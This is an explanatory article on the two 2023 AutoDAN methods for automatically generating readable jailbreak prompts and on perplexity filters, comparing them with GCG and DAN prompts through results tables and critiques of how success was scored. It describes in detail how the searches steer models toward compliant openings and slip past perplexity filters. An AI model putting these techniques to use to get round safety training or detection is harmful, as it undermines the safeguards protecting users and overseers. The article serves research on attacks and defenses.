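# AutoDAN: two 2023 methods for automatically generating readable jailbreak prompts

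## How perplexity filters detect automated jailbreak prompts

AutoDAN is the name of two methods for attacking large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Two research groups published them independently in October 2023. Each method automatically writes jailbreak prompts, meaning text that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. An earlier program could already do this, but its prompts were mostly gibberish, and a simple statistical test called a perplexity filter detected them. The AutoDAN prompts are readable and pass the test.

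### Handwritten and automated jailbreaks

Companies train their chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to such a request by submitting a modified version of it. A reply that addresses the request counts as on-topic whatever its quality, even if its information is wrong.

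People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand and shared them online. In the best-known family, "Do Anything Now" (DAN), the user asks the model to play a character with no restrictions. Wei and colleagues attribute the success of these prompts to a conflict between training a model to follow instructions and training it to refuse harmful requests. In their account, a DAN prompt contains so many instructions about the character that the model follows them instead of refusing.

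DAN prompts are long-winded but ordinary prose. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 handwritten jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. The prompts averaged 555 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), about one and a half times the length of regular prompts.

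Somebody has to think up each handwritten jailbreak, and once it is public a company can block it or train its model against it. Both AutoDAN papers start from this weakness, but the evidence only partly supports it. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, Shen and colleagues found that about 71% of the prompts in their test succeeded less than a tenth of the time. But five prompts had reached a 95% success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of those had been online for more than 240 days. Changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts also raised their success rate against the updated ChatGPT from 48% to 86%, so blocking seems to work much better against the exact wording of a known prompt than against the idea behind it.

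In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the search for jailbreak prompts. Their method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a string of extra tokens. It searches for the string that makes the model most likely to begin its reply with a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is how to" followed by a restatement of the request, because a model that begins this way will usually go on to answer. In each round, GCG uses the model's gradients, which indicate roughly how changing a token would affect the probability of that opening, to shortlist replacement tokens. It then measures the actual effect of a sample of them and keeps the best. This requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals.

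GCG's objective does not reward grammar or sense, so the resulting strings mix punctuation, scraps of code and half-words from several languages. GCG still succeeded with 99 of 100 harmful requests on Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, and with 56 of 100 on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. The strings also transferred, meaning that those built against one model worked on others. Zou and colleagues tried several strings built on open models against commercial models whose internals they could not see. At least one string worked for 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but for only 2.1% on Claude 2.

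To run these tests, the same group built AdvBench, a set of harmful requests phrased as instructions, on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and threatening behavior. The group reports 500 requests, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in the earlier of the two *AutoDAN* papers, count 520 in the set they used. The usual measure on AdvBench is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers under attack.

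Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made a "reasonable attempt" at the task, and they allowed for human judgment. Both AutoDAN papers use a simpler test, which searches each reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I am sorry" and counts a success if it finds none. This test wrongly counts off-topic replies and refusals whose wording isn't on the list. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who wrote the second *AutoDAN* paper, checked the test against 600 replies they had labelled by hand. It overstated the attack success rate for all three models they checked, by 9% for GPT-4, 10% for Vicuna-7B and 15% for GPT-3.5.

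### What perplexity measures

A language model works by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. That makes it possible to score any existing text by how probable each of its tokens was, given the ones before it. Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens))

The formula averages the logarithms of the probabilities, reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm. For example, four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a product of 1/64, so their perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. Four tokens with a probability of 0.001 each have a perplexity of 1,000. Perplexity can be read as the average number of equally likely options for each token, about three in the first text and 1,000 in the second. Fluent text has low perplexity because each word makes the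 next fairly predictable, while a GCG string has high perplexity because almost nothing in it follows from the preceding text.

A perplexity filter computes the perplexity of each incoming prompt and flags the prompt if the result exceeds a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks, but it also raises the false positive rate, the share of ordinary prompts that the filter wrongly flags. When attacks are rare, even a small false positive rate can mean that most flagged prompts are ordinary. If 100 prompts in a million are attacks, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% flags about 10,000 ordinary prompts and at most 100 attacks.

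The perplexity score also depends on which model computes it, so a threshold chosen for one model is of little use with another. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) lists this dependence among the drawbacks of perplexity.

Averaging over the whole prompt can also hide a short stretch of gibberish. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with a probability of 0.25 each, followed by 20 gibberish tokens with a probability of 0.001 each. The ordinary part has a perplexity of 4 and the gibberish has a perplexity of 1,000, but the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 7. A windowed filter addresses this by splitting the prompt into short chunks and flagging the prompt if any chunk has too high a perplexity.

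### Two tests of the filters in 2023

Within weeks of the GCG paper, two groups had tried perplexity filters against GCG's attacks. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) ran the published GCG code on 67 of the harmful requests and obtained 1,407 attack prompts. They compared these with roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven datasets, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks. They scored all the prompts with GPT-2, an older, freely available language model. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Some of the rest still contained the search's meaningless starting string, and the researchers set these aside as harmless. All the attacks they considered relevant scored above 200.

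The perplexities of ordinary prompts varied more, and some were ten times higher than those of the attacks. Many of these high-perplexity prompts were very short, which gave the model little context for predicting each word. Others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. No single perplexity threshold separated ordinary prompts from attacks well.

Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on two features, a prompt's perplexity and its length. GCG prompts are both long and improbable, while the improbable ordinary prompts were mostly short, so using both features separates them much better than perplexity alone. They compared the approaches by F2, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct and gives more weight to the first. On the test data, the best perplexity threshold, about 1,000, scored 87.2%, and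 the classifier scored 94.2%.

Almost all of the remaining errors came from handwritten jailbreak prompts. Alon and Kamfonas had included 79 of these, aimed at GPT-4, and their perplexities looked like those of regular text. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set and none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks. (The two researchers write that every miss was a handwritten prompt, but their table includes four missed GCG attacks.) Liu and colleagues later measured a similar gap, also with GPT-2. A handwritten DAN prompt had a perplexity of about 23, while GCG prompts averaged between 459 and 1,532, depending on the model under attack. The filters therefore detected only one way of producing jailbreaks.

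Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a plain filter and a windowed one, with windows of 10 tokens, on five open chat models of about the same size as Vicuna-7B. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any unmodified AdvBench request, so every one of these harmful requests passed, and the filters could only detect the string that GCG had added. Without a filter, GCG had an ASR of 79% on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco, although Guanaco already complied with 31% of the requests without an attack. With either filter, no attack prompt got through on four of the models. On the fifth, ChatGLM, 1% passed the plain filter and none passed the windowed one.

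On AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions, the plain filter wrongly flagged 6.3% of prompts on average. The windowed filter flagged 8.9%, ranging from 2.5% on ChatGLM to 16% on Guanaco. Jain and colleagues judged that a service could not turn away about one in ten legitimate requests, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defenses instead of discarding them. One such defense, tested in the same paper, used a second model to paraphrase the prompt and lowered the attack success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%.

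### Why the filters looked hard to evade

A defense that stops an existing attack may fail once the attacker knows about it. In image recognition, attackers with full knowledge of a detector had repeatedly found images that fooled both the detector and the classifier. Jain and colleagues therefore tested their own filter against an attack designed to evade it. They changed GCG's objective to reward low perplexity as well as a compliant opening, and varied the weight of the two goals.

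The search could not satisfy both goals, jailbreaking the model and keeping perplexity low. As the weight on low perplexity grew, the attack success rate (ASR) fell below the rate for harmful requests with no attack. At the largest weight where the attack still had any effect, nearly all the prompts passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. Shorter strings did somewhat better. The best compromise, a string half the usual length, had an average ASR of 52%, and about a third of those prompts passed the windowed filter. Some attacks therefore still get through, but far fewer than on an unprotected Vicuna, where GCG succeeds nearly every time.

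Readable adversarial text is hard to generate partly because text offers fewer possible changes than images do. An image attack can change thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts, whereas a text attack has to replace whole tokens and has few of them to work with. Zhu and colleagues point out that changing an early word can alter the meaning of the entire sentence, so a method that edits a fixed-length string at arbitrary positions seldom produces readable text. Jain and colleagues estimate that a GCG attack already takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than an attack on an image classifier, which left little room for a harder search.

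These findings apply to the search methods of mid-2023 and don't show that readable jailbreak prompts are rare or hard to find. Handwritten prompts had already proved that readable ones exist. Jain and colleagues wrote of their own result, "This weakness of text optimizers may rapidly change in the future." Alon and Kamfonas acknowledged that their proposal would be irrelevant to an attack whose prompts matched the perplexity of human text. By the 2025 revision of *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, the filters had nevertheless become an established defense, and low perplexity had become "a de facto constraint" on new attacks.

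### The gap and the two papers named AutoDAN

In the autumn of 2023, a company could blocklist readable, handwritten jailbreak prompts because there were a limited number of them. Automated methods could generate unlimited prompts, but these were unreadable, so a perplexity filter could catch them. Neither defense would stop a program that generated readable prompts on demand. Both AutoDAN papers describe attempts to build such a program, and both report that the resulting prompts get past perplexity filters.

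Both methods are named after DAN, and the two groups chose the name independently. Liu and colleagues, four researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the University of Southern California and the University of California, Davis, posted their paper on 3 October 2023 and published it at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, with the subtitle *Generating Stealthy Jailbreak Prompts on Aligned Large Language Models*. Their AutoDAN rewrites a handwritten DAN prompt with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that recombines and varies the best candidates over many rounds.

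Nine researchers at the University of Maryland and Adobe Research released Zhu's AutoDAN later the same month. It uses gradients to write new text one token at a time and needs no handwritten prompt to start from. Zhu and colleagues presented the paper at a workshop of the NeurIPS conference in December 2023 as *AutoDAN: Automatic and Interpretable Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, then changed its subtitle to *Interpretable Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* for COLM 2024, a conference on language modeling.

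## Liu et al.: rewriting known jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm

Liu et al.'s AutoDAN starts from a handwritten DAN jailbreak and searches for rewritten versions that work better on a chosen model. Because this seed prompt already worked some of the time, Liu et al. expected to find better jailbreaks among similar prompts, so AutoDAN has a much smaller space to search than GCG.

### How the search works

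GPT-4 first rewords the seed many times, keeping its meaning and approximate length but varying the vocabulary and sentence structure. These versions form the starting population.

The program then scores each member of the population. It combines the prompt with the harmful request and calculates how likely the model under attack is to begin its reply with the target response, a compliant opening of the kind that GCG also aims for. The score is the logarithm of that probability:

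score = log P(target response | jailbreak prompt, request)

Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better. A score of −1 means the model has about a 37% chance of producing the opening, and a score of −2 means about 14%.

The highest-scoring prompts go into the next round unchanged, so the search never loses its best result. The program fills the remaining places by drawing prompts at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their scores. If the only two candidates had scores of −1 and −2, it would choose the first with a probability of e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or about 73%, and the second about 27% of the time. Weaker candidates stay in the draw because they may contain useful sentences that stronger ones lack.

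The program then swaps sentences between pairs of the chosen prompts, and GPT-4 occasionally rewords one of the results. A second level of the method changes individual words. The program gives each word, except very common words and proper nouns, the average score of the prompts that contain it, and averages this with the word's score from the previous round to smooth out chance variation. High-scoring words replace their near-synonyms in other prompts. These word scores are crude, since a word can score well merely because it appears in a good prompt.

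Liu and colleagues also built a simpler version that works only on sentences. In the run they plot, its best score soon stopped improving, while the two-level version kept finding better prompts. They describe the simpler search as stuck in a local minimum, where none of its usual changes improves the result. That is plausible, because exchanging sentences mostly reshuffles existing material, which achieves little once the candidates have become alike. The two-level version can also make smaller changes by replacing individual words.

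The search ends when the model's reply contains none of the stock refusal phrases, or when it reaches its maximum number of rounds. The search took about 12 minutes per request on one data-center graphics processor, compared with about 15 minutes for GCG.

The method needs the probability that the model assigns to a particular reply, but not the model's gradients, which GCG requires. A chat service that returns only text doesn't provide that probability, so Liu and colleagues built their prompts on open models and tested whether they transferred to commercial models.

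### Results with and without a perplexity filter

In their main test, Liu et al. ran a separate search for each of the 520 AdvBench requests, using three small open chat models. The perplexity filter used the same threshold as Jain and colleagues, which was the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request. The table gives the prompts' average perplexity and the attack success rate (ASR), which counts a response as a success if it contains no refusal phrases.

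| Model | Method | Perplexity | ASR without filter | ASR with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Handwritten seed | 23 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| | GCG | 1,028 | 45.4% | 0% |
| | Liu's AutoDAN | 54 | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | Handwritten seed | 23 | 34.2% | 34.2% |
| | GCG | 1,532 | 97.1% | 39.2% |
| | Liu's AutoDAN | 46 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Guanaco-7B | Handwritten seed | 23 | 36.2% | 36.2% |
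| | GCG | 459 | 98.1% | 40.6% |
| | Liu's AutoDAN | 39 | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Without a filter, both automated methods succeed almost every time on Vicuna and Guanaco. They differ substantially only on Llama-2, where GCG fails more than half the time. AutoDAN's headline advantage of about 60 percentage points exists only with the filter on.

GCG did better against this filter than in Jain and colleagues' tests, where almost none of its prompts passed. This may be because Jain and colleagues optimized their added strings against Vicuna and Guanaco together, while Liu and colleagues ran GCG for each request and for twice as many steps. The two groups may also have computed perplexity with different models, which would change the threshold. A filter that lets through about 40% of GCG's attacks is fairly weak. Liu and colleagues also didn't test a windowed filter, which might catch an awkward word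 substitution.

### Why the prompts are readable

The handwritten seed also passed the filter. Its ASR was the same with and without the filter on all three models, and its perplexity was lower than that of any automated prompt. The search therefore started from a prompt that could already pass the filter.

The search starts with readable text and changes it only in ways that usually preserve sense, such as exchanging complete sentences, substituting synonyms or having GPT-4 reword a passage. This keeps the prompts readable even though the score doesn't measure readability. The prompts still lose some fluency. Their average perplexity rose from 23 to between 39 and 54, with the highest figure on Llama-2, the hardest model to attack.

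The search made the jailbreak much more effective. On Llama-2, the original prompt worked for 12 of the 520 requests, while the set of prompts produced by the search worked for 316. This is consistent with Jain and colleagues' finding that a search over arbitrary tokens struggles to find prompts that both have low perplexity and jailbreak the model. Liu's AutoDAN avoids that problem by starting from text written by a person, whereas Zhu's AutoDAN generates readable text without a seed.

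Liu and colleagues measured how much each component of their method mattered by adding the components one at a time and attacking Llama-2 with each version. They also tested the resulting prompts on GPT-3.5.

| Version of the method | ASR on Llama-2 | ASR on GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level search with a generic seed and synonym replacement | 27.3% | 30.2% |
| With the DAN seed | 41.5% | 45.4% |
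| With rewording by GPT-4 as well | 56.2% | 61.9% |
| With the word level as well (the full method) | 60.8% | 65.8% |

On Llama-2, the DAN seed and GPT-4's rewording each added about 14 percentage points, and the word-level search added fewer than five. These gains might differ if the components were added in another order. The basic genetic algorithm and the version with the DAN seed both did worse than GCG's 45.4%, and the method overtook GCG only once GPT-4 reworded the prompts.

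In a separate test on 100 requests, Liu and colleagues used the sentence-level version and created its starting population by replacing words with dictionary synonyms. The ASR was 33%, compared with 51% when GPT-4 did the rewriting. They found GPT-4's versions more fluent and sensible.

Even the weakest version in the table started from a prompt written by a person. Liu and colleagues replaced the DAN prompt with another text of similar length, which told the model to act as an assistant that answers every query. The experiment therefore measures how much a good seed improves on a plainer one. It does not show whether the genetic algorithm could produce a readable jailbreak without a human-written seed.

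### Paraphrasing and adversarial training

Liu and colleagues also tested two other defenses from Jain and colleagues' paper, using Vicuna and 100 AdvBench requests. The first, paraphrasing the prompts with GPT-3.5, cut GCG's ASR from 97% to 6% but reduced that of Liu's AutoDAN only from 97% to 68%. The researchers found that GPT-3.5 usually dropped GCG's garbled string when paraphrasing. It kept the meaning of the AutoDAN prompts, and with it much of their effect.

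The drop of 29 percentage points after paraphrasing suggests that some of the attack's strength depends on its exact wording. But 68% is still about twice the unparaphrased seed's success rate on Vicuna in the main test, so the search had probably found more than a lucky choice of words. A direct comparison would require running the seed through the same paraphraser, but the experiment covered only the two automated attacks.

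The second defense was adversarial training, which mixes attack prompts into a model's training data so that the model learns to resist them. It barely changed either result, leaving GCG at 94% and Liu's AutoDAN at 93%. Because it failed about equally against gibberish and readable prompts, the test provides little evidence about the value of readability. Jain and colleagues had themselves described adversarial training for language models as an open problem.

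### Transfer to other requests and models

A prompt built for one request often worked for others. Liu and colleagues tried each prompt on the next 20 requests in AdvBench and got an ASR of 81% on Vicuna, 79% on Guanaco and 28% on Llama-2, compared with 31%, 35% and 13% for GCG. An attacker could therefore reuse a successful prompt instead of running a new search for each request, although the reused prompt would usually fail on Llama-2.

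The prompts also transferred between some of the models. Those built on Llama-2 succeeded for 73% of requests on both Vicuna and Guanaco, compared with 14% and 12% for GCG's prompts. Prompts built on either of these weaker models worked on Llama-2 only 6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the seed prompt and 60.8% for prompts built on Llama-2 itself.

Among commercial models, Liu's AutoDAN worked far better against GPT-3.5 than against GPT-4. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, its prompts had an ASR of 71% when built on Vicuna and 66% when built on Llama-2, while GCG's rates were 7% and 17%. On GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version, the ASR of Liu's AutoDAN was under 1%, and GCG's was practically zero. The two targets differ in both capability and date, so the comparison can't show which of these made GPT-4 harder to attack. Liu and colleagues left the newest commercial models to future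 work and said their main purpose was to test open models.

Liu et al. suggest that readable prompts transfer better because gradients fit GCG's strings too closely to the model under attack, whereas a search over words finds weaknesses that models share. Their experiments don't test this explanation directly. The prompts may also transfer because DAN was written for ChatGPT. But the original wording succeeded for only 0.4% of requests on GPT-3.5, so the rewriting mattered. OpenAI may have trained the model against well-known DAN prompts, in which case even modest changes could have restored their effect. Shen and colleagues saw something similar when they altered a tenth of the words in known jailbreaks.

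### Limits of the evidence

Liu and colleagues attacked Llama-2 without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message and can use to tell the model to refuse harmful requests. An earlier version of the paper listed only the amount of computation required as a limitation. The revised version adds that the genetic algorithm performs poorly on Llama-2 with a robust system prompt, and compares the problem to vanishing gradients, where the training signal becomes too small to guide learning. Presumably none of the candidate prompts then makes the target response much more likely, so the algorithm has little basis for choosing among them. The 60.8% result therefore comes from a less protected model than a careful developer would release.

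The scoring is a second weakness. The search stops as soon as a reply contains none of the listed refusal phrases, and the main ASR uses the same test. GCG had the same stopping rule, so this doesn't obviously favor either method, but both could stop at a reply that avoids these phrases without answering the request. The test also counts a full answer as a failure if the model adds that the activity is illegal.

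As a check, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each reply essentially answered the request. The ranking on Llama-2 stayed the same, with 65.6% for Liu's AutoDAN and 43.1% for GCG. On Guanaco it reversed, with GCG ahead by 97.5% to 93.7%. GPT-4's scores also give little reason to include the word level on the two easier models, where the simpler sentence-level version did slightly better than the full method.

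The researchers then compared both scoring methods with the majority vote of five people, using Llama-2's replies to GCG attacks for the first 50 AdvBench requests. The refusal-phrase test agreed with the people on 76% of the replies, and GPT-4 on 90%. The test and the people each counted seven successes but disagreed about 12 replies, so they must have had only one success in common. A scorer that marked every attack as a failure would have agreed with the people on 86% of the replies.

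GPT-4 did better, but it overcounted successes. It counted 12, and the reported agreement implies that these included all seven that the people had identified. The sample is small and contains no replies to Liu's AutoDAN, so it can't be used to correct the main results.

Later research supports the concern about refusal phrases. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that phrase matching correlates poorly with human judgments, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) calls it a weak proxy for compliance. The best of the six newer scoring methods that Mu compared agreed with human labels on 92% of replies in one dataset and 95% in another. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reran Liu's AutoDAN on Vicuna in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. Its ASR was 100% when scored by refusal phrases but 64% when scored by a model that also rated how specific and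 convincing the replies were. The near-perfect scores on Vicuna and Guanaco are therefore best read as the share of requests that the models didn't openly refuse, which may be well above the share they usefully answered.

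## Zhu et al.: writing readable prompts one token at a time

Zhu's AutoDAN extends the harmful request itself from left to right rather than rewriting a handwritten prompt, selecting words that read naturally and also push the model toward the target response. It needs fuller white-box access than Liu's AutoDAN because it uses the model's gradients as well as its probabilities.

### Choosing each token

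Zhu's AutoDAN favors probable next tokens, as a chatbot does when it writes, but adds a second term to the choice:

score = log P(token | text so far) + w × effect on the target response

The first term is the log-probability that the model under attack assigns to the token as ordinary language. The second reflects how likely the model is to give the compliant opening if the prompt includes that token. The weight w sets the balance between the two. Once the program chooses a token, it keeps it and moves on to the next, so each new token only has to fit the words before it. GCG, by contrast, keeps changing tokens throughout its string.

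The first term takes little computation, because a single run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token. The exact effect on the target response takes much more, because it must be calculated separately for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. The program therefore chooses in two steps. It first uses gradients to estimate the effect of every token at once, adds the log-probabilities, and shortlists the tokens with the best totals. It then calculates the exact effect of each shortlisted token and uses the corrected scores to choose one.

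The gradient estimate depends on which token currently fills the position, so the program repeats both steps with its latest choice in place until the same token ranks first twice. This takes about four rounds per token.

Both steps need the attack term and the readability term. If the first step shortlists tokens by gradient alone, most of them make no sense in the sentence, and the second step can only pick the least awkward one. If it shortlists only the most natural continuations, few of them affect the target response. When Zhu and colleagues removed the attack term from either step in a test on Vicuna-7B, the attack success rate (ASR) fell almost to zero. When they removed the readability term from the first step, the perplexity of the prompts rose above 100.

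This also helps explain why it is hard to make GCG's prompts readable by penalizing high perplexity, as Jain and colleagues tried to do. In the version that Zhu and colleagues used for comparison, the penalty applies only in the second step, after GCG has used gradients to choose the shortlist.

### Why the balance depends on context

The weight w is constant, but its influence varies from word to word. Where many words would fit about equally well, the attack term can determine which one is chosen. Suppose two candidate tokens have log-probabilities of −2.0 and −2.3, or probabilities of about 14% and 10%. If their weighted attack terms are 0 and +1, their scores are −2.0 and −1.3, so the second token is chosen with almost no loss of readability.

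At other points only one word fits well, such as the last word of a set phrase. The log-probabilities might then be −0.1 and −6.0, or about 90% and 0.2%. With the same attack terms, the scores are −0.1 and −5.0, so the first token wins easily. The program therefore steers the text mainly where several words would fit, and otherwise completes the phrase with the expected word.

### The perplexity-filter test

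Zhu and colleagues built a perplexity filter that scored prompts with Vicuna-13B, a larger version of Vicuna-7B. To choose a threshold, they collected more than 20,000 ordinary prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared online. A threshold of 884 flagged 10% of them. Jain and colleagues had considered a similar rate too high for a real service, so a company would probably set a higher threshold and let more attacks through. The filter was also harder to pass because it scored only the text that the attack had added, so a readable request couldn't hide a gibberish suffix.

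In the main test, each method produced a single suffix for 25 AdvBench requests, and the researchers then tried that suffix on 25 others. The table shows the results on the unseen requests, averaged over five runs and scored by checking the responses for refusal phrases.

| Model | Method | Suffix perplexity | ASR without filter | ASR with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | No attack | – | 4.0% | 4.0% |
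| | GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0% |
| | GCG with fluency penalty | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% |
| | Zhu's AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Guanaco-7B | No attack | – | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| | GCG | 615,979 | 96.0% | 0% |
| | GCG with fluency penalty | 287 | 87.2% | 69.6% |
| | Zhu's AutoDAN | 42 | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Pythia-12B | No attack | – | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| | GCG | 8,603 | 100% | 0% |
| | GCG with fluency penalty | 484 | 94.0% | 78.7% |
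| | Zhu's AutoDAN | 63 | 95.5% | 95.5% |

As with Liu's AutoDAN, the advantage over GCG depends on the filter. Without it, GCG did somewhat better on all three models.

The Vicuna results are the clearest evidence for the new method, because Vicuna rarely complied without an attack and the filter stopped most of the fluency-penalized prompts. On Guanaco, the fluency penalty alone already achieved most of what the new method did, with an average perplexity well below the filter's threshold. The Pythia result is weak evidence about jailbreaking, because Pythia is a research model without safety training and answered 84% of the requests with no attack. After filtering, the penalized version of GCG succeeded less often on Pythia than the plain requests did.

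### Can any perplexity filter stop it?

Lowering the threshold would hardly help against the Vicuna suffixes. Their average perplexity was 12, far below the median of 126 for ordinary prompts, so the attack text was more predictable than most of what people type. The filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts to bring the ASR below 60%. Zhu and colleagues concluded that no perplexity filter could effectively defend against their method.

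The figure of 12 is probably low partly because the filter used a larger version of Vicuna-7B, the model that had guided the writing. Suffixes written with Guanaco and Pythia scored 42 and 63 on the same filter. Those scores are still well below the median for ordinary prompts, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the writing model and the filter being related.

The researchers considered only filters that flag high perplexity. Judging from their results, fewer than a tenth of ordinary prompts were as predictable as most of the successful Vicuna suffixes, so a filter could in principle also flag text that is too predictable. An attacker who knew about such a filter could probably evade it by giving readability less weight.

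Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) supports the general point with evidence from a different kind of attack, which hides malicious instructions in material that the Gemini model retrieves, such as emails. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against a search that produced gibberish, but poorly against one that produced readable text.

The claim is weakest for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the hardest to attack of the open models Zhu and colleagues tested. For this model, they built each suffix for one request, tried it on 25 others, and had GPT-4 judge the replies. With the balance between readability and attack that had worked on the other models, the ASR on unseen requests was only 11.3%, about the same as GCG's 11.7%. Giving the attack more weight raised the ASR to 35.0% but also raised the average perplexity from 225 to 769.

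That average is close to the threshold of 884, and the suffixes varied widely, with a reported spread of ±576. Zhu and colleagues give no filtered ASR for Llama-2, but their filter would probably have flagged a good share of these suffixes. They acknowledge that the method had to sacrifice readability to jailbreak this model.

The comparison with GCG on Llama-2 is also unreliable. GCG's ASR on the requests it had trained on was 33.3% ± 57.7, which matches one success in three runs, but the paper describes its results as averages of ten runs. Suffixes built on several requests also did unexpectedly worse on Llama-2 than those built on one, and the researchers suspected a fault in their own implementation.

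### Transfer to other requests and commercial models

Readability seemed to help most when a suffix was built from few requests. When Zhu and colleagues built each Vicuna suffix for a single request, both Zhu's AutoDAN and GCG always succeeded on that request. On 25 unseen requests, without a filter, AutoDAN's ASR was 77.6% and GCG's was 44.0%. A likely reason is that a gibberish string can exploit quirks of one request, while an instruction in plain language usually makes sense after many requests.

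The pattern was less clear on the other models. On Guanaco, Zhu's AutoDAN beat GCG 69.3% to 57.6%, but GCG with a fluency penalty reached 70.4%. On Pythia, plain GCG did best. With 25 training requests, GCG's suffixes generalized better than the readable ones on all three models.

Zhu and colleagues then tested suffixes built using Vicuna-7B against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure had one filter for harmful prompts and another for harmful replies, so an attack had to pass both and also jailbreak the model. Zhu's AutoDAN succeeded in 58.9% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 28.9% on GPT-4, compared with 12.8% and 0% for GCG. Zou and colleagues had reported higher rates for GCG on both models, but they had tried several strings on each request and built them using more than one open model.

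Azure's prompt filter stopped about 21% of the readable prompts and only 10% of GCG's, perhaps because harmful intent is easier to recognize in readable text. An additional perplexity filter stopped all of GCG's prompts and none from Zhu's AutoDAN. The reply filter had little effect, reducing the readable attack's ASR by about seven percentage points on GPT-3.5 and half a point on GPT-4. Either the filter missed many harmful replies, or many replies counted as successes were harmless.

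Two of the researchers labelled a separate sample of 600 replies by hand, and their labels suggest that many replies were harmless, especially on GPT-4. The sample came from combining ten suffixes with 20 unseen requests on each of three models. They judged whether each reply engaged with the request, stayed on topic and contained harmful content.

| Model | ASR by refusal phrases | ASR by human labels |
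|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 97.0% | 85.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.0% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4 | 23.5% | 10.5% |

The gaps are about 11, 16 and 13 points, somewhat larger than the overestimates stated in the paper's text. For GPT-4, the refusal-phrase test more than doubled the success rate. If it inflated each model's Azure result by the same proportion as before, the success rates would fall from 28.9% to about 13% on GPT-4 and from 58.9% to about 46% on GPT-3.5. These adjustments are rough because the reply filter may have changed the mix of replies, but the readable attack still beats GCG on GPT-4, where GCG scored zero.

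GPT-4's replies were harder to judge because they often began as if complying and then turned to something harmless. Even the human labels involved some guesswork, and 48 of the 600 replies were too ambiguous to label. In one, GPT-4 responded to a request about explosives by describing the classroom experiment of mixing baking soda and vinegar.

Mu's comparison of scoring methods included 330 replies from a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, none of which explicitly refused. People judged only 73 successful jailbreaks, although a refusal-phrase test would presumably have counted nearly all 330. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *AdvPrefix* that models attacked with Zhu's AutoDAN often gave the compliant opening but no complete, realistic answer.

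### Strategies in the generated prompts

The score rewards only readable text and a compliant opening, but some of the resulting prompts resembled ones that people had written. Zhu and colleagues sorted their examples into two groups. Some prompts moved the request into another setting, such as a fictional world, a foreign language or computer code. Others added several instructions about how to answer, such as using a certain format, combining styles or quoting from books.

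These groups match the two explanations of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues had proposed a few months earlier. One of these, mismatched generalization, occurs when a model can understand a request in an unusual form but hasn't learned to refuse it, because its safety training covered a much narrower range of text than the rest of its training. Wei and colleagues showed this with requests in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 could read Base64 and answered requests that it refused in plain English. A fictional or foreign-language setting may work in a similar way.

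Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for conflicts like the one they saw behind DAN prompts, between following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Prompts with many instructions may exploit the same conflict. To test this explanation, the researchers gave GPT-4 a set of rules that discouraged typical refusals. GPT-4 then answered some harmful requests, but it answered none when they reversed the rules. Competing objectives also explain why a compliant opening to a response is effective, since refusals rarely follow an enthusiastic start in the text models learn from.

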